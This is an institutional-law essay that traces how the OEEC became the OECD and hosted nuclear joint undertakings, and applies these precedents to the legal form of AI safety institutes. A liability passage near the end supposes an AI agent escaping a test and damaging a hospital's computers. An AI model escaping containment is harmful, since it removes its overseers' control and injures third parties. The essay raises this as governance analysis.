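The Council used this freedom often. In 1950 the members created the European Payments Union, which every month replaced the separate debts between members with a single balance for each country. The United States supplied $350 million in working capital. In 1953 the Council added a European Productivity Agency, which ran projects such as training films and study visits to America. A majority of the agency's governing body could approve a project, but the host country could object.

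In *Continuity in the Law of International Organization*, Hahn, who was one of the OEEC's lawyers, describes its history as a series of reforms. In his account, the 1948 convention described the OEEC's functions only vaguely, apart from those concerning American aid, and the Council's later decisions defined what the organisation did.

### A nuclear agency inside an economic organisation

In June 1955 the Council adopted a first decision on cooperation in the peaceful use of nuclear energy. In July 1956 it set up a steering committee to propose joint action and draft the statute of an agency. The committee reported in September 1957, the Council adopted the statute on 20 December, and the European Nuclear Energy Agency came into being on 1 February 1958. No parliament had to ratify the statute, because it was a Council decision rather than a treaty.

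The preamble to the decision (OEEC, 1959) relies in particular on Articles 13, 15 and 19 of the convention, which concern the power to take decisions and set up subsidiary bodies. It doesn't cite the clause about other functions. The Council apparently saw nuclear power as one more means to a sound economy, and so thought it needed a new body but not a new function.

The Council also recorded that the agency was compatible with Euratom, the nuclear community that six OEEC members had founded by treaty in March 1957. The agency was meant for a wider group, including Britain and the Scandinavian countries.

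The new agency had no legal personality, so it could not own property or sign contracts in its own name. According to Hahn, it was an organ of the OEEC, and only the OEEC could do these things. Anyone who wanted to build a plant through the agency therefore had to decide who would own the plant.

The agency's statute provides for this with "joint undertakings". The Council has amended the statute several times, and the current version, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1995), sets out a procedure for them:

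1. A group of countries declares that it intends to set up a joint undertaking.
2. The group does the preparatory work within the organisation at its own cost, "whatever the position adopted by other participating countries".
3. It keeps the agency's steering committee, on which all the participating governments sit, informed of its progress.
4. The countries in the group conclude a separate agreement that creates the undertaking. A restricted group of the steering committee, made up only of those countries, can then supervise it.
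5. The undertaking reports to the steering committee every year.

Under the statute, each agreement should also let other countries join later or benefit from the results. Spending under special financial rules goes into a separate part of the budget. Countries that do not contribute must abstain when the Council approves it, so they cannot stop a project by voting against its funding.

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement an optional programme. An organisation runs or sponsors the activity, but only the members that join it pay for it and govern it. CERN's supplementary programmes work similarly. The European Space Agency, founded in 1975, relies on optional programmes for much of its work. All its members pay for a basic scientific programme, but each can opt out of projects such as the Ariane rocket by declaring that it is not interested. Members of the nuclear agency instead have to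 declare an interest in order to join a project.

### Eurochemic, Halden and Dragon

Groups of members started three joint undertakings within about fifteen months. Hahn considers them one of the most important achievements in the law of international public services and says the agency was the first to apply the idea to nuclear energy.

| | Eurochemic | Halden | Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Reprocessing plant at Mol, Belgium | Research reactor in Norway | Experimental reactor at Winfrith, England |
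| Legal instrument | Treaty creating a company, December 1957 | Agreement of June 1958 | Agreement of March 1959 |
| Who joined | Twelve countries, later thirteen | Norway, Austria, Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Euratom | The same partners |
| Who paid | Shareholders, with later support from governments | Norway for the reactor, the partners jointly for research | The partners, with Britain and Euratom paying most |
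| Who owned the plant | The company | The Norwegian atomic energy institute | The UK Atomic Energy Authority held it for the project |

Eurochemic was legally the most ambitious of the joint projects. It was set up to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means dissolving the fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. The founders wanted a pilot plant that would train European engineers and serve paying customers, so they created an international company with its own legal personality and about $20 million of capital. Governments, public bodies and some private firms held the shares. The treaty and the company's statute governed it, and Belgian law applied only to matters they didn't cover.

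Because Eurochemic was created by treaty, it had to wait for ratification, and the treaty took effect only in July 1959. Its plant opened in 1966 and stopped reprocessing in 1974. By then several of its shareholders had built or planned their own plants, so Eurochemic had in effect trained engineers for its competitors.

Halden was much simpler. Norway's atomic energy institute was already building the reactor, and its partners agreed to pay for a joint research programme there. They initially signed up for three years, then kept renewing the agreement. The reactor ran until 2018 and belonged to the Norwegian institute throughout.

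Dragon falls between the two. The partners built a new type of high-temperature reactor, cooled by helium, but did not create a company to own it. The UK Atomic Energy Authority provided the site and acted as the project's legal representative, for example by signing its contracts. The partners planned to spend £10 million over five years. They extended the project several times, and it ended in 1976 after Britain and its partners failed to agree on further funding. Britain kept the reactor and was responsible for dismantling it.

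The OEEC is the closest precedent for a coordinating body that took on development. It was created to divide American aid, and less than ten years later it was sponsoring the design and operation of nuclear plants. It did this without amending its convention, and member countries could decline to fund reactors they did not want.

The OEEC is a weaker precedent for an AI safety institute for two reasons. It provided a framework in which some of its members could develop technology together, but it never owned or operated any of the three plants. And the nuclear agency, like the IAEA, had a mandate to promote technology from the start, since its purpose was to further "the development of the production and uses of nuclear energy".

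An AI institute could still copy any of the three arrangements. Under a Halden-style agreement, a member that already has a large computing centre would open it to a few partners for experiments, which could begin within months. A Dragon-style agreement suits a group that wants to train one near-frontier model for research and trusts one member to hold it. If the partners want to offer a model to users, they need an owner like Eurochemic that can sign contracts with customers and be held liable for damage.

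However, a government that stayed out of Dragon could be fairly confident that an accident in Dorset would not reach it, whereas one that stays out of a training run may still be harmed by the model. The rule that non-participants must abstain on the budget looks much less reasonable for a training run, because they bear part of the risk.

Governments faced a version of this problem with nuclear energy, since the plutonium from a reprocessing plant can be used in bombs. The agency's statute therefore requires a security control to ensure that joint undertakings serve only peaceful purposes, and leaves the details to a special convention. The members also negotiated a convention in 1960 on who pays for nuclear damage. An equivalent rule for AI would let all the institute's members, including those outside the project, inspect its security and vote to suspend the project on safety grounds.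 Members outside the project would have no say over its budget or scientific aims.

The promise to share results with non-participants is also harder to keep. Eurochemic could publish its engineering reports without giving anyone plutonium. The most valuable result of a training run is the model's weights, and an agreement that entitles every member to "benefit from the results" could oblige the partners to hand over those weights. The drafters would have to say whether the phrase means the weights, access to the model through the institute's computers, or only the research papers.

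An optional programme can also outgrow the organisation that hosts it without any change in the charter. If twelve countries spent €100 million a year on testing models, and five of them started a training project that cost €1 billion a year, those five would control about 91 per cent of the money spent under the institute's name. The institute's director would probably give them more attention, and its best engineers would want to work on the project.

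### Why the members wanted a new treaty

The OEEC's second transformation began with a dispute over trade. In 1957 six of its members, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, agreed to form the European Economic Community, a common market with a shared external tariff. Seven others, led by Britain, responded by planning a looser free trade association, and another five belonged to neither bloc.

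The OEEC tried to bring all its members into one free trade area and failed. At a Council meeting in December 1958, delegations accused one another of taking unacceptable and unreasonable positions, and the British diplomat Paul Gore-Booth later called it "the worst conference I have ever attended". Patel reports that the chairman avoided calling another meeting for many months, fearing a further display of disunity. Because the OEEC needed every member's agreement, it had little to offer them when they disagreed about its central subject.

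The OEEC also had less work to do on payments, because most members' currencies had become convertible at the end of 1958, as the Belgian government's memorandum to its parliament mentions (Chambre des Représentants, *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention*, 1961). At the same time, many African countries were becoming independent and needed aid, and Western governments worried about economic competition from the communist states.

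The United States wanted an organisation that would coordinate aid to poorer countries, with itself and Canada as full members. Both had taken part in the OEEC as associates since 1950, with influence but no vote. They could not become full members because Article 25 of the 1948 convention limited membership to European countries.

Hahn observes that amending that article might have been legally enough, as amendment had been when governments reformed the International Labour Organization in 1945–46. He thinks the main reason for a new convention was political. American and Canadian negotiators argued that their parliaments and voters would more readily accept an organisation with a new name and partly new functions than one whose rules and customs had developed before the two countries were full members.

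The Europeans had reason to be nervous about this plan. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after President Wilson helped design it, and in 1950 Washington had dropped its own proposal for an international trade organisation because Congress resisted it. The OEEC's deputy secretary-general warned in 1960 that Europeans might give up a working treaty to satisfy the Americans and then find the effort wasted.

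### The negotiations of 1960

On 21 December 1959 the leaders of France, West Germany, Britain and the United States called for new forms of economic cooperation. Ministers from thirteen countries met in Paris from 12 to 14 January 1960 with a representative of the European Economic Community. They prepared three resolutions, which all twenty governments concerned adopted. One set up a group to coordinate aid, another dealt with trade between the two blocs, and the last began reforming the OEEC.

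The January meeting appointed four experts to draft a convention and decide which of the OEEC's functions should continue. They were Randolph Burgess of the United States, Bernard Clappier of France, Xenophon Zolotas of Greece, and Gore-Booth, who had strongly disliked the 1958 meeting. They reported in April.

Senior officials discussed the report on 24 and 25 May and disagreed about how much the new organisation should do about trade, how it should handle aid, and whether the OEEC's old decisions would remain in force automatically. Ministers settled most of this on 22 and 23 July. Belgium, Switzerland and Sweden had wanted to keep most of the OEEC's powers over trade, while the United States and France wanted a fresh start. As a compromise, ministers agreed to give up the code that obliged members to free their trade and to create a trade committee that could act quickly if one member's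 measures hurt another.

The ministers then asked a preparatory committee to finish the text. Its chairman was Torkil Kristensen, a former Danish finance minister whom they had chosen to lead the new organisation. The committee worked from 13 September to 18 November. One of its hardest problems was that the United States refused to accept a definite commitment to coordinate economic policy. The final text requires members only to avoid "developments which might endanger" their own or other countries' economies, and to take coordinated action "where appropriate".

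Ministers of the twenty countries met in Paris on 13 December, completed their work on the convention and signed it the next day, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*.

The drafters allowed the convention to take effect before every signatory had ratified it. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) provided that the convention would take effect as soon as all twenty signatories had ratified it, or on 30 September 1961 if at least fifteen had done so by then. Seventeen had, so the OECD came into being on that day. Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands ratified later. Until a signatory ratified, it could take part in the OECD's activities on terms agreed with the organisation.

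A separate protocol dealt with the old convention. Only the eighteen OEEC members signed it, because Canada and the United States had never been parties to that convention. In Hahn's view, international law did not strictly require the protocol, since Article 15 of the new convention already implied that the old one would end. But several governments' constitutions did not allow them to revise a treaty by implication.

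On the day the new convention took effect, the protocol also ended the 1948 convention for every country that had signed the protocol. A government that was slow to ratify the new convention therefore could not keep the old charter in force, whereas the IAEA's amendment clause allows slow governments to do so.

### One legal person, with its decisions up for renewal

France and the United States originally wanted all the OEEC's decisions to expire, so that any single government could keep an old rule out of the new organisation. Most other governments wanted the rules to continue unless the members changed them. Under the compromise in Article 15 of the new convention, the OEEC's legal personality "shall continue in the Organisation", but its decisions, recommendations and resolutions "shall require approval of the Council to be effective".

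Patel's archival research shows how much the OEEC's own officials influenced this result. Alexander Elkin, its legal adviser, proposed keeping the OEEC's legal personality in a memorandum of 28 January 1960. The secretariat then gave the four experts long lists of what they would have to recreate if they dissolved the organisation, including ownership of its headquarters and contracts for water and electricity. In late March Elkin persuaded Burgess, the American expert. The staff had an obvious interest in their employer's survival, but they also knew the contracts, which the experts did not.

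Hahn worked for the same organisation but found the practical arguments less convincing. He suspected that closing the OEEC and transferring its property to a successor would have been easier than the experts believed, and he thought the procedure for choosing which decisions to keep was much more complicated than anyone had expected.

His analysis separates an organisation's continuity as a legal person, with the same property, debts and treaties, from the continuity of its work. With states the two usually go together. The OEEC's reform showed that an international organisation can remain the same legal person while its members reconsider its work from the beginning. Nothing in Article 15 would have legally prevented the new Council from abandoning all of the OEEC's activities.

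The preparatory committee reviewed the OEEC's decisions one by one. It recommended keeping some with only formal changes and others with substantive ones. It let some decisions lapse but kept the principles behind them. All the others expired when the new convention took effect.

To make sure the new Council would follow these recommendations, the twenty governments signed a memorandum promising to vote for the decisions on the list. Canada and the United States could each opt out of a decision by giving notice within ten days of depositing their ratification. Neither used this right, because the committee had already marked the decisions that would not apply to them.

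The OEEC's productivity agency had signed contracts that required payments years into the future. The OECD had to honour them because it was the same legal person as the OEEC, but the OEEC's budgets had lapsed along with its other decisions, so the new Council had to vote the money again. An AI institute that had leased chips for five years could likewise find, after a reform, that its lease was still valid but that it had no authority to pay the rent.

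Hahn also asked what happens to outsiders who had made agreements with the old body. If an organisation keeps its legal personality but changes its work drastically, its partners may say that they never agreed to deal with such a body. He concluded that members cannot impose this continuity on outsiders, who have to consent, although they may do so by failing to object in time. The IAEA had made an agreement with the OEEC in 1960, and in March 1962 the IAEA's board decided that the agreement needed no further confirmation. Hahn suggested that this decision was easier because the OECD was doing the same nuclear work as the OEEC had, through the same bodies.

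### What the OECD lost and what it kept

The largest loss was the trade code, under which members had removed quantity limits on nearly 95 per cent of their private imports from one another. After 1961 they left trade rules to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a worldwide treaty, and to the two European blocs. The productivity agency closed, and an ordinary committee replaced the ministerial committee on agriculture.

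The OECD also had less power over its members' economic policies. The 1948 convention committed governments to draw up general programmes for production and trade and to use their best endeavours to carry them out. The 1960 convention provides for consulting, carrying out studies and taking part in agreed projects. The OECD can still take binding decisions, but a decision does not apply to a member that abstains, and it binds any other member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Patel describes the result as a lighter organisation that works mainly by setting standards, monitoring and spreading ideas.

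The OECD kept many of the OEEC's working arrangements. It stayed in the Château de la Muette in Paris, and its lawyers only had to correct the owner's name in the French property registers. Staff contracts continued, although the new secretary-general could dismiss people under the existing staff rules if their work disappeared. Some lost their jobs, and the assembly of the Council of Europe complained that their compensation was inadequate. The European members kept their monetary agreement, and the codes on services and capital movements also continued.

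The OECD also kept the OEEC's Council of all the members, its rule of unanimity, and its specialised committees, which did most of the work. Hahn expected the Council to interpret the OEEC decisions it had approved as the OEEC had over thirteen years of practice, unless all the members agreed on a new interpretation.

The nuclear agency passed into the OECD intact after the Council approved its statute on the first day. The change hardly affected the joint undertakings, because they had their own agreements. According to Hahn, the reform did not affect treaties that governments had concluded under the OEEC's auspices, and references to the OEEC in them came to mean the OECD. An AI project with its own founding agreement could likewise survive a political crisis in the institute that sponsors it. Even if opponents won a new charter that forbids the institute from training models, the project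 could continue.

### The International Energy Agency

In 1974 some OECD members used the organisation to take on much stronger duties than its convention imposed. Arab oil producers had cut supplies in October 1973, and the United States wanted the importing countries to prepare together for another shortage. France objected because it saw the plan as a confrontation with the producers.

The governments in favour used two instruments. On 15 November 1974, the OECD Council adopted a decision establishing the International Energy Agency as an autonomous body within the OECD. Three days later, sixteen countries signed a separate treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program. It obliged them to hold emergency stocks of oil, to cut consumption in a crisis and to share supplies if the group lost at least seven per cent of its normal supply.

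The Council's decision and the treaty each did something the other could not. The decision placed the new agency within the OECD and gave it a secretariat and the use of the OECD's legal personality. Article 9 of the OECD convention lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, and Article 20 lets it finance special activities on whatever basis it chooses, so it could charge the cost to the participants. The treaty created the participants' duties and gave them their own voting rules. Votes were weighted partly by oil consumption, and a majority could take many decisions that would have needed unanimity in the OECD.

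France, Finland and Greece abstained when the Council voted. Under Article 6, an abstention does not block a decision, but the decision does not apply to the country that abstained. If France had voted against the decision, the others would have had to set up their agency elsewhere. France stayed outside the agency until 1992.

The participants also applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, as far as their own laws allowed, instead of waiting for their parliaments. It took full effect in January 1976. The OEEC's founders had also used provisional application in 1948. Founders of an AI institute who want parliaments to decide on training runs should rule out provisional application for that purpose.

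### What an AI institute would need to repeat these routes

An institute can add joint projects as the OEEC did only if its council can create subsidiary bodies and its mandate is wide enough to cover their work. The OEEC's aim of "a sound European economy" could easily include nuclear power. A mandate for "testing advanced AI models" could not include building one for public use, so the charter would also need a clause like the one in Article 12 that lets members agree on other functions. The clause is safest if it requires unanimity, since otherwise it would amount to an open mandate.

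The members that do not want the project must also be willing to abstain. France could tolerate an energy agency that it did not join because other countries' oil stocks did it no harm. But a government that believes a large training run is dangerous has good reason to vote no. Members are therefore more likely to abstain on a project they consider a waste of money than on one they fear. The supporters could improve their chances by offering the others inspection rights, or a veto over releasing the weights, in exchange for letting the project begin.

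A subsidiary body without legal personality cannot own the chips and the model, so the partners would have to choose a host to own them, as the Halden and Dragon partners did, or create a company by treaty. Choosing a host is faster, but Norway and Britain were left with the reactors when those partnerships ended. The host of an AI project would be left with the model's weights, which are worth far more to it than an old reactor.

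A new convention on the model of 1960 requires much more political effort. The OEEC's members made that effort because their organisation had almost stopped working and because the United States, whose participation they badly wanted, preferred a new treaty. An AI institute's members might do the same if an important country offered to join only if the institute built models as well as testing them, or if they split over how to respond to a serious incident. The 1960 negotiations took less than a year, but the governments had worked together for twelve years and already had a secretariat to draft the documents.

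The institute would also need the consent of the AI companies it works with before it became a developer. These companies give testers access to unreleased models on the understanding that the testers will not use what they learn to compete with them. If the institute started developing models, a company could make the argument Hahn anticipated, that its agreement was with a different kind of body. Keeping the same legal personality would not settle the matter, and the institute could lose the access it was founded to use.

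## Legal form: directorate, network, agency or treaty organisation

The OEEC was a legal person, so it could sign contracts on behalf of its nuclear agency. The British and American AI safety institutes are parts of government departments and are not legal persons themselves, so the departments own their equipment and sign their contracts. A different legal form would change what an institute can own, how far ahead it can plan and which governments can share control of it.

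The table compares five forms. It gives the usual position, since the details depend on national law and on each body's charter.

| | Part of a ministry | Non-binding network | Statutory agency | Foundation or company | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | No, the state owns it | No | Yes, if the statute makes it a legal person | Yes | Yes |
| Sign long contracts | Through the ministry | Through a member | Usually, within limits set by ministers | Yes | Yes |
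| Set its own pay | Rarely | No staff of its own | Depends on the statute | Yes | Yes, with its members' approval |
| Keep money across years | With the finance ministry's consent | No money of its own | Depends on the statute | Yes | Yes, if its financial rules allow |
| Admit foreign governments as co-owners | No | Nothing to own | Rarely | A company can; a foundation has no owners | Yes, as members |
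| Survive a change of government | If the new ministers want it | Yes, perhaps with fewer members | Usually, though its budget may shrink | Yes, if it has its own income | Yes, though a member can withdraw |

These differences matter much more to a body that trains models than to one that only tests them. A company that leases chips will want a multi-year commitment, while a ministry normally gets its money from parliament a year at a time. Engineers who can manage a large training run also earn far more than most civil servants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies, but it has needed only about a hundred of them.

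Statutory agencies vary the most. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is a corporation that Parliament created by an Act of 2022. It can own property and set staff pay. Its functions include developing and exploiting scientific knowledge, which gives it a clear legal basis for training AI models. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by order until 2032, though Parliament could repeal the Act sooner.

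### The British institute

AISI had four names in less than two years, and Parliament did not have to vote on any of the changes. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it was now the AI Security Institute.

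Kyle also changed the institute's stated focus. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on the criminal misuse of AI and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same press release, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The new focus and Kyle's claim could both be true if the institute was already concentrating on security, as its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained. But ministers could have ordered a complete change of direction in the same way.

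In July 2026 Prime Minister Burnham broke up the ministry that housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him and his ministers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the department also took charge of AI strategy and of increasing AI use in public services. AISI therefore tests products that its own department is promoting, a milder version of the IAEA's conflict between promoting and controlling nuclear technology. In October the government announced another £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

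Ministers could use the same kind of announcement to tell AISI to train models. Giving AISI the power to demand access to a company's model for testing would be legally harder, because it would require legislation.

Money is the main restraint. Under a 1932 understanding between the Treasury and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, ministers should obtain specific legislation before spending large sums on a new function year after year. Experimental training runs would probably fit within the government's existing powers to fund research, but a permanent programme to build large models might need an Act. Ministers who want British AI models could instead use the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes as investing in domestic companies.

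### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it.

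People disagree about how much changed in 2025. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that the administration dismantled the institute and changed its mission from safety to deregulation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, thinks it kept many of the same functions, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Obernolte's view seems more accurate about its daily work, since CAISI was still testing frontier models in July 2026.

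By then, however, the administration had interfered with CAISI in other ways. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

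CAISI also had little say in the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It seems to have tested one of them only days before the company took it offline, but senior officials and business leaders close to the president had far more influence. Neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

The British and American institutes have nearly the same legal form, but in 2026 the British institute (AISI) gained money and a place close to the prime minister, while the American one lost its leader and its freedom to publish. Wallsten treats both as examples of how fragile government bodies are. The American case supports this view, but AISI's growth since 2025 does not. Ministers who can enlarge a body without legislation can shrink it just as easily, and its legal form does not determine which they will do.

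A minister's control over a directorate would be a bigger problem for a developer than for a tester. If a new minister stops a programme of tests, the institute keeps the results it already has, but it may have little to show for the money if the minister stops a training run halfway. A minister could also order a directorate to release a finished model, because any internal rule against release would be a policy that the minister can change.

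### What a statute would change

Members of Congress have made several proposals to give CAISI a legal basis. Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. An earlier version had passed a Senate committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, compared with the roughly $15 million CAISI had in 2026, part of it borrowed.

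The draft also contained limits on state AI laws that most Democrats opposed, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would write CAISI's existing role into law. It would raise the centre's funding to only $20 million, because a House rule prevented the committee from going higher.

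A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but one that only listed its functions would not have kept Burns in his job or kept the assessments public. Congress would also have to protect the head from dismissal and require the centre to publish its assessments. The centre would still be part of the Commerce Department and have no property of its own.

Putting CAISI's functions into law would protect its testers from a hostile president, but it could also make a later move into development harder. At present CAISI relies on NIST's general authority for research and standards. The draft Great American AI Act would have it develop voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports a permanent CAISI but wants it to concentrate on standards. If Congress enacted a list of functions like the draft's and a president later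 wanted CAISI to carry out a large training run, opponents could argue that lawmakers had considered what CAISI was for and left development out.

The committee's bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department. The Energy Department has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there would probably do more to make AI development feasible than renaming it again.

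Britain has no comparable government bill for AISI. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, but it wanted a separate regulator to hold the new powers (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The regulator could pause dangerous training and block a model's release, and AISI would supply technical evidence. That division would help if AISI ever built models, because a different public body would have authority over them.

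The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. His immediate plan was to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover AI incidents, which would not change AISI's status. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI, which it defines by its capacity to seriously damage Britain's security. The ban would presumably apply to a public institute too, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considers the bill unlikely to progress without government support.

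### The international network

Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as "intended to be a forum".

The statement lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. In each, the members say they "plan" to do something and add "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". On testing, for example, they plan "to work towards building common best practices", which "may include" joint exercises. A treaty would normally use "shall" for a duty. Because each institute decides what is appropriate, a member could share no test results without breaking a promise.

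The members also agreed to work "in line with our mandates", so joining does not give an institute the right to train models if its government allows it only to test them. The statement has no rules on voting, contributions or withdrawal. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written shortly before the launch, describes the network as a gathering of entities rather than an entity itself.

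Before the network could own a computer or train a model, its members would have to create:

- an owner, which could be a new legal person or one member acting for the rest
- rules on who belongs and how they make decisions
- a budget and a way to divide the cost
- a staff, or at least people on loan from the members
- a mandate that includes building models

Adan and colleagues propose a structure for the network of AI safety institutes. Countries with established institutes would be voting core members, those with newer efforts would be associates, and companies and universities could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the leading institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating places for others. The members would fund it jointly. These changes would make the network better at coordinating tests, but it would still need an owner for its computers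 and a mandate to use them for training.

A network can achieve a lot without becoming a legal person. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has a secretariat at the OECD and no founding treaty. But standards cost little to produce. If a network trained a model, the host would own the model, and the other members would have to rely on whatever separate agreement they had made with the host.

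In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They had no treaty to amend when they dropped "safety" and "institutes" from the name. The new name, if anything, suggests work further removed from development. Wallsten's view that such a network is only as durable as its most fragile member seems too pessimistic for a body with no shared property. If one institute stopped attending, the others could continue their joint tests, though they would lose its expertise and perhaps its access to models.

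### Turning a ministry directorate into a treaty organisation

Suppose Britain and eleven other states agree to turn AISI into an international institute that tests models and may later train them. They sign a treaty, which creates the institute only once enough of them ratify it. The British government must normally lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. It can then give the institute legal capacity in British law by an order under the International Organisations Act 1968. Meanwhile, a preparatory team inside AISI can draft staff rules and a budget.

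The OECD kept the OEEC's property and contracts because it was the same legal person. AISI has no legal personality, so Britain would have to transfer each part of its work separately.

The staff matter most, because the rest is of little use without them. AISI's employees are civil servants, and an international institute would have to offer them new jobs, with different pay, pensions and probably tax treatment. Some could go on loan for a year or two while they decide. But they would still have a British employer, and other members might doubt their independence when the institute tests a model the British government wants to use. When Burnham reorganised the ministries in 2026, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave after random reorganisations. If 20 of about 100 specialists left, the new institute might have to postpone tests for months.

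AISI's contracts for computing, offices and outside research legally belong to the British government. To transfer one to a new institute, the government, the institute and the supplier usually all have to agree that the institute will replace the government as the customer. The supplier could demand a higher price, or refuse because it does not know whether the new institute will pay its bills. To avoid a gap in service, the government could keep the contract for a time and let the institute use the service. But a computing contract written for testing may not allow a large training run, so the institute should check the terms before promising its members more than testing.

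AISI could share its testing software, Inspect, on the first day, because it is open source and several other national institutes already use it. AISI would need a company's permission to share test results that contain the company's secrets, and intelligence agencies' permission to share material that came from them. It may fully own its methods for breaking a model's safeguards, but sharing them with twelve governments increases the chance of a leak. The government should sort the files before the treaty takes effect, and keep the most dangerous ones until the institute has proved it can protect them.

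The agreements on access to models would be the hardest to replace. Companies made them voluntarily with the British government, and Adan and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to allow tests if the results will go to more countries. Each developer would need to sign a new agreement with the institute, and would probably want to know which governments would see its model and whether the institute might become a competitor. Unlike the present arrangement, the treaty could oblige member states to pass laws that require companies to cooperate. Those laws would apply only to companies within the members' jurisdiction, so the treaty would add much less if the United States stayed out.

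The last problem is liability. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an AISI test in March and damages a hospital's computers, the institute takes over in June, and the hospital discovers the cause in September. Britain should pay, since it ran the test, but the handover agreement needs to make it liable. The agreement also needs to cover faults that Britain left behind, such as a weakness in the testing software that causes an accident only after June.

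International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a hospital that the institute harmed might have nowhere to sue unless the treaty waived that immunity or provided for arbitration. Creditors could also struggle to recover their money. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation in London that bought tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council's member governments were not liable for its debts. Anyone leasing thousands of chips to an AI institute set up by treaty would therefore want a guarantee from its member governments.

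Britain would probably keep its own small testing team for work it did not want to share. It would also lose the freedom it has used since 2023 to rename, move and enlarge AISI. If the institute later wanted to build models, British ministers would have to persuade eleven other governments, which might be why those governments had insisted on a treaty.

### A public laboratory or an endowed institute

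The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a "CERN for AI" that would build large models from the start. It listed seven legal requirements for the institution, including the freedom to hire at competitive salaries, accept private money, sell products and admit countries outside the EU as full members. It then commissioned The Good Lobby to compare six existing institutional models, among them the original CERN, Euratom and imec, a Belgian non-profit company that researches computer chips.

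The analysis recommended a joint undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can create without a new treaty. It rejected a treaty organisation like CERN mainly because founding one would take too long. The faster route would give national parliaments less opportunity to consider whether a public body should build frontier models.

The blueprint keeps control with the participating governments. Their representatives would appoint the director and approve major decisions to train or release larger models. Each country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and the biggest decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Two boards of independent experts would audit the laboratory and advise the governments but could not overrule them. A separate plan would specify in advance when growing risks require stricter oversight, so its triggers would tighten the safeguards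 instead of adding functions. The laboratory would license its closed models to trusted companies, which would run them for customers.

Wallsten proposes an institute that governments do not control and that does no hands-on work with AI models. About fourteen resident scholars would study how companies and states compete over AI and which rules might work, at a cost of roughly $12 million a year. He compares them to the strategists at RAND, an American research organisation, who developed the theory of nuclear deterrence without needing uranium. The institute would have its own board, be based away from political capitals and be funded by an endowment that donors could not take back.

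Wallsten argues largely from what happened to other bodies. Besides the two government institutes, he cites Oxford University's closure of its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although it was influential and had outside funding. He also argues that groups funded by AI companies tend towards consensus and avoid conclusions that would make their funders uncomfortable. These examples support the case for a secure income and an independent board, but they do not show that researchers can do without models, and Wallsten accepts that safety institutes and company testers still need access to them. Without models, his scholars could work out whether states would obey a treaty on AI, but not how training makes a model deceptive.

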